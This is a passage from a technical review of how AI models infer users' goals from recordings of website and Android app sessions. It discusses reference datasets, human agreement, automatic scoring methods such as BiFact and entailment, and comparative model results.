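To test the procedure, three of the researchers judged goals that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written for 50 recordings from each of two datasets, one of websites and one of Android apps. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two raters each say yes 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is 0.25 / 0.32, or about 0.78.

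The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.79 for fulfilment and 0.77 for satisfaction on web tasks, and 0.91 and 0.86 on Android tasks. Berkovitch and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to have a single annotator judge each model in their main experiments.

That was a reasonable way to save effort, but the three raters had helped to devise the procedure. People who had only the written instructions might agree less often, particularly about what a user could have known. Kappa also measures only consistency. If all three raters handle the difference between "a truck" and "a Colorado" in the same way, they will agree whether or not that way is sensible.

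### How well do people do?

Berkovitch and colleagues then measured how well people can infer the goals. Two people who work in natural-language processing and didn't know the datasets each wrote goals for 50 web and 50 Android recordings. The researchers asked them to write the most likely goal as a command that would make sense to someone who had never seen the site. They also asked them to assume that users knew what the site was for but not what was on it that day. An annotator compared their goals with the reference goals and with each other.

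| Recordings | Goals compared | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Writers with reference | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web | Writers with each other | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Android | Writers with reference | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android | Writers with each other | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The recordings fulfilled the goals the writers gave, so where those goals differed from the reference, it wasn't because the writers had invented events. With only about 50 recordings in each group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points for the 81% and about 7 for the 94%. The two web figures are too close to tell apart, but the gap on Android, between 76% and 94%, is much larger.

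For the web recordings, the reference and both writers' goals all matched in 72% of cases, only two of the three matched in 24%, and none matched in 4%. The writers' goals matched each other in 81% of cases, including about 9% where neither matched the reference.

Berkovitch and colleagues give no such breakdown for Android, but the table is enough to estimate one. If the two writers' goals match each other, either both match the reference or neither does. Only one writer can match the reference, then, only in the 6% of recordings where the two differed. For the writers to average 76%, both must have matched the reference in 73% to 76% of recordings. In another 18% to 21%, the two writers independently gave the same goal, but the dataset gave a different one.

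### When the recording does not contain the answer

Most of the Android disagreements arose because the reference was more specific than the writers' goals. Often the phone was already in the state that the instruction asked for. In one example, the instruction was to turn Wi-Fi on, but it was already on, so the person only opened the Wi-Fi settings. A viewer would infer a goal such as "Show WiFi settings". Turning Wi-Fi on through the settings can satisfy that goal too, but opening the settings doesn't turn Wi-Fi on. Cases like this would explain why the Android comparison has many partial matches and almost no complete misses.

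The same thing happens with instructions to open an app and install it first if necessary. If the app is already on the phone, the recording shows only someone opening it. Search tasks gave the writers little trouble, because the user types the goal into the search box. In shopping tasks, the writers often couldn't tell why the person chose an item when the instruction was to choose the cheapest one or the first result.

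The truck with 12-inch wheels, which was also the cheapest on the list, is a harder case because the person completed the task. The recording fulfils both "Book a 12-inch wheel truck" and "Book the cheapest truck". On another day, the cheapest truck might have different wheels, so fulfilling one goal doesn't guarantee fulfilling the other, and the writers' answer doesn't match. Yet no earlier action had pointed to wheel size, and price is a common reason for choosing a truck. Berkovitch and colleagues found that the writers' misses on the web were typically of this kind. When no action pointed to an unusual requirement, the writers gave a more probable one instead or left the requirement out.

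### Is human performance a ceiling?

Cohen and colleagues cite the human results as a practical upper bound for the task. They write that different people's goals matched each other in only 80% of web recordings and 76% of phone recordings. But in the original table, those figures are for how often people's goals matched the reference. People's goals matched each other in 81% of web recordings and 94% of phone recordings.

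The mistake makes almost no difference for the web, but on Android it makes goals look much more subjective than they were. The two writers nearly always agreed about what the recording showed, and most of the shortfall came from references that included something the recording didn't show.

The 80% and 76% figures are useful human baselines for agreement with these particular references, but a model could exceed them without understanding recordings any better than people do. The writers hadn't seen the datasets before. A model trained on thousands of examples from those datasets could learn, for instance, that a visit to a settings page usually comes from an instruction to switch something on, even when nothing changes. It would then answer "Turn WiFi on" and match the reference where both people failed.

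Agreement between writers, about 81% on the web and 94% on Android, is better evidence on the separate question of how clearly a recording points to one goal. These figures aren't strict limits either, because they come from one pair of people, and two people can agree on a goal the user didn't have, as in the truck example.

The human baseline of 76% on Android also doesn't apply to the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. It comes from a dataset called Android in the Zoo, while they tested their models on AndroidControl. They also scored answers by the share of individual facts that agreed, whereas the baseline counts whole descriptions that match. An answer with four facts right and one wrong gets most of the credit under their method but doesn't count as a match in the baseline, so a model with a fact score of 0.76 has not reached the human level.

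### Where the references come from

The groups that built the borrowed datasets differed in who wrote the instructions and whether anyone later compared them with the recordings.

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to propose tasks for 137 popular websites and then carry them out. They showed the workers sample tasks from ChatGPT for inspiration but rejected proposals that were too similar. Workers could revise a task's description after finishing it. The researchers then checked all 2,411 examples and discarded 61. Among the remaining 2,350, they edited 390 descriptions to fit the recorded actions better and removed unnecessary steps from 187 recordings.

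This checking makes Mind2Web the cleanest of the three datasets for goal inference, but it also makes the task easier. In about one in six examples, someone who had seen the recording edited the reference afterwards, so it is partly an account of what the worker did. The checking will have removed some requirements that never appeared on screen and some of the detours that real users take. Even so, Berkovitch and colleagues rejected about 5% of their web sample, for reasons including badly rendered pages and missing boxes around the clicked element.

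Their Android recordings came from Android in the Zoo, a filtered part of the much larger Android in the Wild. That collection has 715,142 recordings but only 30,378 different instructions, which came from crowd workers, the researchers themselves, language models and technical documentation. The person performing a task had often not come up with it themselves. *Android in the Zoo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that many recordings didn't match their instructions. In 13 of the 15 recordings with the instruction to check the settings for the Spotify app, the person never opened Spotify.

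To build the smaller dataset, the researchers sampled 7,180 recordings and had ten annotators check whether each one completed its task. The annotators accepted 5,147 (72%), and the researchers then kept one recording per instruction, which left 2,504. Even after this filtering, Berkovitch and colleagues rejected 17% of their Android sample because the recording didn't fulfil the reference. They removed these examples before the human comparison, so the 76% comes from cleaned data. They scored models automatically on the whole test sets, which still contain such examples.

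The action labels in Android in the Wild are also unreliable. Annotators for *AMEX* (2024), another Android dataset, re-examined part of the Android in the Wild test set and judged a trained agent's actions correct more often than the original labels. For goal inference, a wrong action label is usually less serious than a wrong instruction, but it could still mislead a model that receives screenshots with the actions drawn on them.

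AndroidControl has more varied tasks. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, employed 20 annotators over the course of a year. Each annotator received a general description of a feature, such as creating a note, then chose an app, wrote a specific task and performed it. For the last four months, the researchers also asked the annotators to play 20 invented people with different jobs, hobbies and weekend plans, for variety. The written tasks had to be detailed enough to leave no ambiguity and had to name the app unless it was obvious. The researchers left spelling mistakes in because real users make them too.

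An instruction that is unambiguous for an agent may still be impossible to recover from a recording. AndroidControl's annotators labelled their own recordings as successful, failed or infeasible, but unlike Deng and colleagues, the researchers didn't separately check each instruction against the steps. Cohen and colleagues blame this for the dataset's noisy instructions, many of which still needed correcting after a model had cleaned them.

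Cohen and colleagues also measured how much the reference goals affect a score. Experts wrote new goals for 100 AndroidControl recordings, using the writing instructions from the human baseline. When Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were compared with these goals instead of the dataset's, its F1 for individual facts rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Some of that gain comes from correcting errors in the dataset's goals. The rest may come from an easier test, because the experts worked from the recordings and could not include requirements that the recordings didn't show.

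A later audit, *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025), reports that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed, although elsewhere it puts the share above 70%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many goal descriptions are wrong, because the audit mainly examined whether an agent's next action counts as correct. In one of its examples, the task is to find a recipe for venison goulash, and the dataset accepts only typing the name, though tapping the search bar first is just as reasonable. That would penalise an agent unfairly, but it makes no difference to someone inferring the goal from a recording in which the user has already typed "venison goulash".

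### Other kinds of reference

When researchers assign the task, as in these three datasets, they know what the person set out to do. But the person has no stake in the outcome, and the instruction may include details that never appear on the screen.

Yan and colleagues used users' own reports, which are closer to real intentions. But prompting users each time they switch apps may encourage them to describe one goal per app, and the researchers later screened and standardised the statements.

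Thinking aloud can capture a person's goal as it changes, but it misses whatever they leave unsaid. *GUIDE* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer goals from people's commentary as they worked, and researchers kept 88.68% of the resulting test items after checking them.

Researchers can treat the goal that annotators agree on as correct without asking the user, but this records what viewers find plausible instead of what the user wanted. Chai and colleagues keep an intent if at least two of three annotators name it. Under that rule, "cheapest truck" would have counted as correct because two people wrote it.

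## Can the scoring be automated?

Scoring can be only partly automated. A test set can contain a thousand recordings, too many for people to rate every time a developer changes a system, so most projects use an automatic score. In the main comparison with human ratings, the best of these scores agreed with the human raters at a kappa of 0.51. Human raters judging whether one goal satisfied another had agreed with each other at 0.77 to 0.86.

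### Word overlap

The oldest scores count the words an answer shares with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's word sequences, one to four words long, also appear in the reference, and it lowers the score of an answer that is too short. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR also gives credit for words with the same stem or meaning.

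None of these scores accounts for which words matter. Suppose the reference for the dinner booking is "Book a table for two at a sushi restaurant on Friday at 7 pm", and a model writes the same sentence with "Saturday" instead of "Friday". Thirteen of the 14 words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.93, although the user would get a table on the wrong day. If the model writes "Reserve a sushi dinner for 2 this Friday, 19:00", the goal is right, but only four words match and the score is 0.35.

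### Cosine similarity

Another approach converts the two sentences into embeddings, $u$ and $v$, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity scores identical embeddings at 1 and usually scores unrelated ones close to 0. The FC-MIR and UI-JEPA experiments used SBERT, which works this way. Cosine similarity is much better than word overlap at matching paraphrases, so "book a taxi" and "order a ride" score as similar. But sentences about the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings when their meanings conflict, so "Turn Wi-Fi on" and "Turn Wi-Fi off" may score highly too.

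In Act2Intention, Yan and colleagues call their cosine score "semantic accuracy", which is misleading because their best models' score of about 0.5 doesn't mean that half the goals were right. The researchers took 100 sessions that a model had divided correctly into tasks and examined the quarter with the lowest similarity. Most of those low-scoring answers were too general or left out details, and few had the wrong goal altogether.

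Training can also raise two scores by very different amounts. The fine-tuning that doubled Qwen-2.5-7B's cosine similarity on Act2Intention raised its BLEU score almost tenfold, from 5.2 to 49.9 out of 100, probably because the model also learned the references' phrasing.

Cosine values from different projects aren't comparable either, because they depend on the embedding model and the sentences. FC-MIR's small model scored 0.86 on SBERT after training, but that doesn't mean it infers goals better than a model that scored 0.49 on Act2Intention.

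### Entailment in both directions

Entailment scores are closer to the idea of satisfaction. They come from a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference and the probability that the reference follows from the answer. Cohen and colleagues use a version of the T5 language model and average the two probabilities.

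For the two train tickets to Edinburgh, the probabilities should be near 1 and 0, so their average would be about 0.5, roughly a partial match.

This method compares only the sentences, so it can miss equivalences that depend on the website. For example, "show the highest ranking hotels" and "show the hotels ranking 5 stars" mean the same thing on a hotel site where five stars is the top rating. The method also scores each sentence as a whole. If an answer has five correct details and one that isn't in the reference, the reference no longer implies the answer, so the score for reference-to-answer implication should be close to 0.

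### GPT-4o as a judge

A general-purpose model can use the recording in addition to the two sentences. Berkovitch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definition of satisfaction, the recording and several worked examples, and asked it whether task A satisfies task B. They instructed it to list the requirements of each task, check them one by one and look for a case that would fulfil A but not B if necessary. In one of the worked examples, A is to buy the cheapest flight to London and B is to book a flight there for under $500. The cheapest flight on the screen costs $450, but the correct answer is no because prices change.

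GPT-4o agreed moderately with human ratings, with a kappa of 0.48. Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in the instructions. GPT-4o was instructed that a stricter task satisfies a looser one, whereas under the human guidelines such pairs were usually rejected, as with the Colorado truck. GPT-4o was also instructed to treat "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable, a rule that the human guidelines lack.

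The researchers then compared how often people and GPT-4o judged that a model's answer fully matched the reference. These figures are for 2024 models.

| Recordings | Model that wrote the goal | Matches according to people | Matches according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-4 | 44% | 42% |
| Web | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 54% |
| Android | GPT-4 | 59% | 34% |
| Android | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 36% |

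GPT-4o's match rates are close to those of human raters on the web recordings, but 21 to 25 percentage points lower on Android. The two columns come from different samples, though. People rated about 100 recordings per dataset from the cleaned samples, while GPT-4o rated the full test sets of 506 Android and 1,013 web recordings, including faulty examples.

That difference can explain only part of the Android gap. Suppose 17% of the full Android test set was faulty, as in the sample that people checked, and GPT-4o counted every faulty example as a miss. The 59% that human raters gave GPT-4 would then correspond to 49% on the full set, and Gemini's 57% to 47%. GPT-4o's scores are still 15 and 11 points lower. With only about 100 human ratings per model, some of the remaining gap could be due to chance, but GPT-4o was probably also too strict a judge.

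On the web, where about 5% of the sample was faulty, the same calculation gives 42% and 55%, almost exactly GPT-4o's figures. But the judge and the raters may have disagreed on individual recordings, because a judge that wrongly rejects ten answers and wrongly accepts ten others still gets the right percentage.

### BiFact

The scores described so far treat a goal as a single unit. *Bi-Fact* (Caduri, 2025) splits it into facts, an idea adapted from FActScore, which checks long texts one fact at a time. A language model first breaks the reference and the prediction into short statements of one piece of information each. It then checks each reference fact against the whole prediction, and each predicted fact against the whole reference, taking the recording into account.

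A fact also counts as present if it is a necessary step towards something in the other description. "View settings screen", for example, follows from "change volume in settings". The results give a precision and a recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predicted facts supported by the reference}}{\text{all predicted facts}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference facts supported by the prediction}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

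Suppose the reference is "Book a one-way flight to LAX on Friday" and the model answers "Book the cheapest flight to LAX".

| Fact | In the reference | In the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Yes | Yes |
| To LAX | Yes | Yes |
| On Friday | Yes | No |
| One way | Yes | No |
| Cheapest | No | Yes |

Two of the three predicted facts are right, so precision is 2/3. The prediction covers two of the four reference facts, so recall is 1/2. F1, the harmonic mean, is

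$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

Under the human protocol, this pair is not a match because neither goal satisfies the other. BiFact gives credit for what the model got right. Invented or irrelevant details lower precision, while omissions lower recall. These separate scores are more useful than a single verdict to a developer trying to improve a system.

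The main weakness is that every fact has the same weight. With the same reference, three other answers would score as follows.

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a one-way flight to LAX on Friday | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Book a flight to LAX | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Book a flight | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |

The first answer scores highest, but an assistant that acted on it would try to cancel a flight the user wanted to book. The calculation assumes that the details count separately from the verb, as they do in the example in Caduri's prompt, where "Purchase a ticket" is one fact and details such as "arrives at LAX airline" are others. A model checking the facts might sometimes reject the details of a cancelled flight, but the formula doesn't require it to.

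One remedy is to give the main action more weight. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does this for a related task, in which GPT-5 compares descriptions of how a screen changed after an action. GPT-5 scores each aspect separately, and the user's action and the main editing area count for more than, for example, the title bar. If the main action in the flight example had a weight of 3 and each detail a weight of 1, the cancelled flight would score 0.50, and the two vaguer answers would score 0.80 and 0.67. That order is more sensible, but someone has to choose the weights, and the best weights may depend on what the assistant will do with the goal.

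The number of facts also affects the score. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the references averaged 4.4 facts on Mind2Web and 3.0 on AndroidControl, so a single omission typically lowered the score more on AndroidControl. A sentence can also often be split into facts in more than one reasonable way. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, ran into this problem when checking a model judge that extracts pieces of information from conversations. People and the judge could divide the same information differently, so their answers couldn't be compared piece by piece.

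### Which scores agree with people?

Caduri tested BiFact on 400 pairs of goals for web and Android recordings, taken from the earlier study by Berkovitch and colleagues. People, GPT-4 and Gemini had written the goals, and human annotators had marked whether the two goals in each pair would achieve the same result. Most automatic scores are continuous, so they need a cut-off above which a pair counts as a match. Caduri used 10% of the pairs to choose the cut-offs and the rest to compare the scores.

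In the next table, precision is the share of pairs matched by a score that people also judged to be matches. Recall is the share of the human matches that were also matched by the score. "Entailment" refers to the two-way version, and "GPT-4o judge" refers to the judge described above.

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
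| BLEU | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| BiFact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Judging from the kappas, people considered about 40% of the pairs matches. In 100 typical pairs, BiFact would find 32 of the 40 matches but wrongly accept about 17 of the other 60 pairs. Entailment would find 19 matches and wrongly accept two pairs. The GPT-4o judge would find only 15 and wrongly accept one or two, which supports the view that it was too strict on Android. BLEU would find 31 but wrongly accept 28, so it is almost useless for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

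F1 measures these differences poorly because it favours lenient scoring. A judge that called every pair a match would have a kappa of 0 but an F1 of 0.57, higher than the GPT-4o judge's 0.54.

There is fairly strong evidence that BiFact and entailment agree with people better than word overlap does, but only weak evidence that BiFact beats entailment. Entailment would give the right verdict on about 77 of the 100 pairs and BiFact on about 75. BiFact's kappa is 0.04 higher, but with about 360 test pairs, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The results also depend on the cut-offs. A more lenient cut-off for entailment would have found more matches but also wrongly accepted more pairs.

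Caduri also had people split 36 pairs into facts and calculated precision and recall from their annotations. BiFact's automatic scores correlated with these manual scores at 0.78, compared with 0.52 for entailment. This suggests that a model can carry out the procedure much as a person would. The comparison doesn't test whether the procedure measures the right thing, because the people also weighted every fact equally.

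### How stable is BiFact?

BiFact relies on a language model, so its scores can vary from one run to the next. Cohen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.016 when they repeated the scoring. If two systems differ by 0.02, their order could easily change on another run. A difference of 0.05 or more is unlikely to come from this variation alone, though the choice of test recordings adds further uncertainty.

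Changing the judging model has a larger effect. The researchers normally used Gemini 1.5 Pro to split and compare the facts. Switching to Gemini Flash raised every F1 score by 0.02 to 0.07. The order of the four systems they checked stayed the same on both datasets, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores. However, the judges and the systems under test were all Gemini models, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger check.

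The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Cohen and colleagues compared a single prompt with an early form of their two-stage method, without fine-tuning, on website tasks. With the small Gemini model, the two-stage version scored higher on BiFact (0.72 to 0.66) but lower on entailment (0.22 to 0.33). Its answers contained 4.4 facts on average, compared with 2.8 for the single prompt. The extra facts raised BiFact's recall, but each unsupported one could lower the entailment score for the whole sentence. A developer who wants a full account of the session might prefer the longer answers, while one whose assistant will act on every detail might not.

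The researchers made two small checks by hand. In the first, a rater compared answers from the single prompt and the finished two-stage method on 20 recordings, without knowing which method had produced each answer. The rater preferred the two-stage answer 12 times and the single-prompt answer 4 times, with 4 ties, which agrees with BiFact's ranking. In the second, the researchers examined 20 of the two-stage method's answers for errors and found one that had been scored incorrectly. Scoring it correctly required a detailed understanding of the screen.

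A reported F1 may also differ from the value you would calculate from the precision and recall beside it. For the single prompt on Mind2Web, Cohen and colleagues list a precision of 0.758 and a recall of 0.647, which would give an F1 of 0.70, but they report 0.66. They probably calculated F1 for each recording and averaged the scores.

### Newer model judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its kappa of 0.48 is weak evidence of what current judges can do. Several benchmarks from 2026 report much better agreement with people, but on the related task of deciding whether a computer-use agent did what it was told.

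For *iPrefBench*, two annotators each reviewed 50 agent runs, and the judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.89 on individual criteria and 0.94 on whole tasks. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared three judges with people on 126 runs and found kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. The disagreements were more often about whether the agent had found the right evidence on the screen, especially visual evidence, and seldom about whether it had completed the task.

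*iOSWorld* (2026) reports somewhat lower agreement. Four annotators graded 128 runs between them, and the judge's kappa with each annotator was at least 0.64. It also offers a small test of whether judges favour models from their own family. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more often than an OpenAI judge did.

These judges had an easier job in one respect, because they checked visible outcomes against a known instruction, often with a list of specific criteria. A judge comparing two goals also has to decide what a user could have known beforehand and whether a detail such as "cheapest" would lead to a different result on another day. The higher kappas may be due to better models, clearer questions or both.

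Researchers have also begun to use newer models to compare goals. PIRA-Bench, by Chai and colleagues, uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare all the goals a model proposes for a recording with the set that annotators agreed on. A separate score covers false suggestions. The judge also receives the user's profile, so it can reject a proposal that fits the recording but not the user's budget or preferences. As with the hotel ratings, whether two goals are equivalent can depend on information that neither goal states.

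### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids having to compare free text. In *GUIDE*, the model watches a short stretch of software use and picks the user's immediate goal from four options. The score is the share of correct choices, so no judge is needed. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

The benchmark also has a stricter version, called multi-binary accuracy. The model compares the correct goal with each of the three wrong ones and gets credit only if it chooses correctly all three times. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.4% on the ordinary version and 65.4% on the strict one. InternVideo2.5-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 43.8% to 28.0%.

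Each score drops partly because random guesses are less likely to be right on the strict version. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 71.4% on the ordinary version would correspond to about 67% on the strict one, close to Claude's result. InternVideo2.5-8B would be expected to score about 34% but scored 28.0%, which suggests that some of its correct choices on the ordinary version were less reliable than this calculation assumes.

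Both versions measure whether a model can recognise a goal, which is easier than stating one. In the dinner example, a model might pick "Book a table at a sushi restaurant" from a list without being able to supply the day or the number of guests. The difficulty also depends on the wrong options. "Cancel a booking" and "Write a restaurant review" are easy to rule out, while "Book a table at Hana Sushi" would raise the same ambiguity that human raters face. For *GUIDE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the wrong options and the researchers checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher.

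## How often do models recover the goal of a single finished task?

In the first test, in 2024, general-purpose models recovered roughly half of the goals, while people fully matched 80% of the reference descriptions on the web and 76% on Android. Berkovitch and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro from April and May 2024. A human rater compared about 100 answers per model on each dataset with the reference descriptions.

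| Recordings | Model | Match | Partial match | No match | Recording fulfils the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 14% | 86% |
| Web | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 20% | 87% |
| Android | GPT-4 | 59% | 19% | 22% | 78% |
| Android | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 26% | 17% | 88% |

On the web, Gemini had more full matches than GPT-4 mostly because it chose the right level of detail more often. The recordings fulfilled almost the same share of the goals each model wrote, but GPT-4's goals were often too general. If partial matches also counted, GPT-4 would be slightly ahead, by 86% to 80%, though the split between partial matches and misses is the less dependable part of these ratings.

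With about 100 answers per model, each match rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the two models are tied on Android. Gemini's lead on the web is probably real, because the automatic judge's scores show a similar gap across all 1,013 test recordings.

The last column shows that the recordings fulfilled every goal that the human writers gave, but failed to fulfil 12% to 22% of the goals that the models gave. Both models did well on Android searches and worse on shopping and on installing apps.

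### Small models against a large one

In 2025, Cohen and colleagues tested whether small models could recover a user's goal as well as a large one. They tried a single prompt, end-to-end fine-tuning and their own two-stage method on each of two small models, and gave the single prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro for comparison. The table shows BiFact F1 and the two-way entailment score.

| Model | Design | Mind2Web F1 | Mind2Web entailment | AndroidControl F1 | AndroidControl entailment |
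|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | One prompt | 0.659 | 0.326 | 0.594 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | End-to-end fine-tuning | 0.653 | 0.311 | 0.611 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Two stages | 0.752 | 0.391 | 0.630 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | One prompt | 0.563 | 0.272 | 0.538 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | End-to-end fine-tuning | 0.610 | 0.233 | 0.506 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B | Two stages | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.608 | 0.333 |
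| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One prompt | 0.730 | 0.331 | 0.634 | 0.347 |

On Mind2Web, the two-stage method raised the small Gemini model's F1 by 0.093 over a single prompt, far more than the variation between scoring runs. The small model's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 0.022, but it grew to 0.048 when Gemini Flash was the judge, and the small model also had better entailment scores. It's fair to conclude that the small model did at least as well as the large one on these website tasks.

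The designs were closer on AndroidControl. The two-stage method beat the single prompt by 0.036 and was level with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini included more of the reference facts (recall of 0.767 against 0.688) but also added more that the reference lacked (precision of 0.612 against 0.664).

With Qwen2 VL 7B, the two-stage method clearly beat both alternatives on F1 on AndroidControl, but on Mind2Web it beat fine-tuning by only 0.013, which could be chance. The Mind2Web results for Qwen and Gemini aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers excluded some websites from the Gemini tests to comply with a Google policy on web publishers' content. This cut the Gemini test set from 1,005 recordings to 681.

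The small model has one advantage in the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its second stage was trained on examples from the same datasets, so it could learn how much detail the references usually contain, while Gemini had only a prompt. In a separate run without fine-tuning, the two models were about equal on Mind2Web. The small model scored 0.718 with two stages, and Gemini scored 0.721 with one prompt and 0.732 with two stages. Splitting the task helped the small model much more than it helped Gemini. The researchers didn't fine-tune Gemini, so nobody knows how far ahead it would be with the same training.

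Knowing the style of the references can't explain the whole gain, though. End-to-end fine-tuning also exposed the small Gemini model to that style, but its Mind2Web score didn't improve.

Without fine-tuning or a special design, larger models usually do better. Yang and colleagues compared several models from 2025 on their Chinese phone recordings and scored them with SBERT, which measures similarity of meaning. Four open models with 4 to 16 billion parameters scored 0.61 to 0.70, while the larger commercial model Doubao-1.5-vision-pro scored 0.81.

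### Familiar and unfamiliar websites

A fine-tuned model might do well only on websites that resemble its training data. To help check this, Mind2Web divides its test recordings into three groups: new tasks on websites seen in training, new websites, and new subject areas.

| System | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gemini, one prompt | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.656 |
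| Small Gemini, end-to-end fine-tuning | 0.606 | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| Small Gemini, two stages | 0.732 | 0.817 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.723 |

The two-stage system did best on websites it had never encountered, but so did every other system, including the two that had no training on the dataset, so those recordings were probably easier. Its lead over the single prompt is better evidence. The lead was at least 0.08 in every group, which gives no sign that the method relies on familiar websites. The system had no advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro on new tasks, where Cohen and colleagues suggest that more varied training examples might help.

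### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers also ran ablations with the small Gemini model on Mind2Web, removing one part of the system at a time to measure its contribution.

| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full two-stage method | 0.752 | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| Without the neighbouring steps | 0.711 | 0.794 | 0.698 |
| Without separate fields in the summaries | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
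| Without fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.802 |
| Without removing unsupported facts from the training targets | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.773 |

Even the weakest two-stage version scored 0.711, compared with 0.659 for a single prompt. Most of the improvement on Mind2Web therefore comes from dividing the work into two stages.

Removing the neighbouring steps lowered F1 the most, because the first-stage model then missed more of the user's actions. The other differences are small enough that another scoring run could change their order.

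Without fine-tuning, the model included more of the reference facts (higher recall) but also many more that didn't belong (lower precision). The prompt for the second stage may be partly responsible, because it asks for two or three sentences and its examples narrate steps such as opening an app and tapping a tab, while the references are usually a single short instruction. Leaving unsupported facts in the training targets had a similar but smaller effect. Precision fell by 0.058, as the researchers expected, but recall rose by 0.027, so some of the details the model added were right.

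Fine-tuning mattered much more on AndroidControl. Without it, the two-stage method scored 0.528, below the 0.594 of a single prompt. Its answers averaged 4.0 facts, while the references had 3.0 and the single prompt's answers 2.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored lower with two stages and no fine-tuning (0.512) than with a single prompt (0.634).

### Do people prefer the answers?

The two-stage method won the blind comparison on 20 Mind2Web recordings by 12 to 4. The comparison was based on which answer better described the recording, so the result doesn't depend on the dataset's references or on how BiFact counts facts.

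It is still a very small test with one rater. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The comparison also leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it doesn't show whether a person would prefer the small model's answers to the large one's.

### What happened when experts rewrote the references?

For the 100 AndroidControl recordings with expert-written goals, Cohen and colleagues scored each system's answers against both sets of references.

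| System | F1 with the dataset's goals | F1 with the experts' goals | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gemini, one prompt | 0.580 | 0.652 | 0.072 |
| Small Gemini, end-to-end fine-tuning | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.025 |
| Small Gemini, two stages | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt | 0.635 | 0.724 | 0.089 |

All four scores rose, though the researchers describe the end-to-end model as an exception. Its score rose by 0.025, which is small enough to be due to chance. That model had learned from the dataset's own goals, including their errors, so it's not surprising that it gained the least from better goals. The two-stage model was trained on trimmed versions of the dataset's goals.

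Much of the apparent model error on AndroidControl was therefore label noise, meaning faults in the reference goals. The clearest evidence is the recall of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which missed 25% of the facts in the dataset's goals but only 14% of those in the experts' goals. Its precision also rose, from 0.617 to 0.688, so the experts' goals included some details that had been counted as wrong.

Label noise also hid differences between systems. On these 100 recordings, the two-stage method led the single prompt by 0.016 when scored against the dataset's goals and by 0.049 when scored against the experts' goals. A developer who relied on the dataset's goals might have decided that the extra stage wasn't worth adding.

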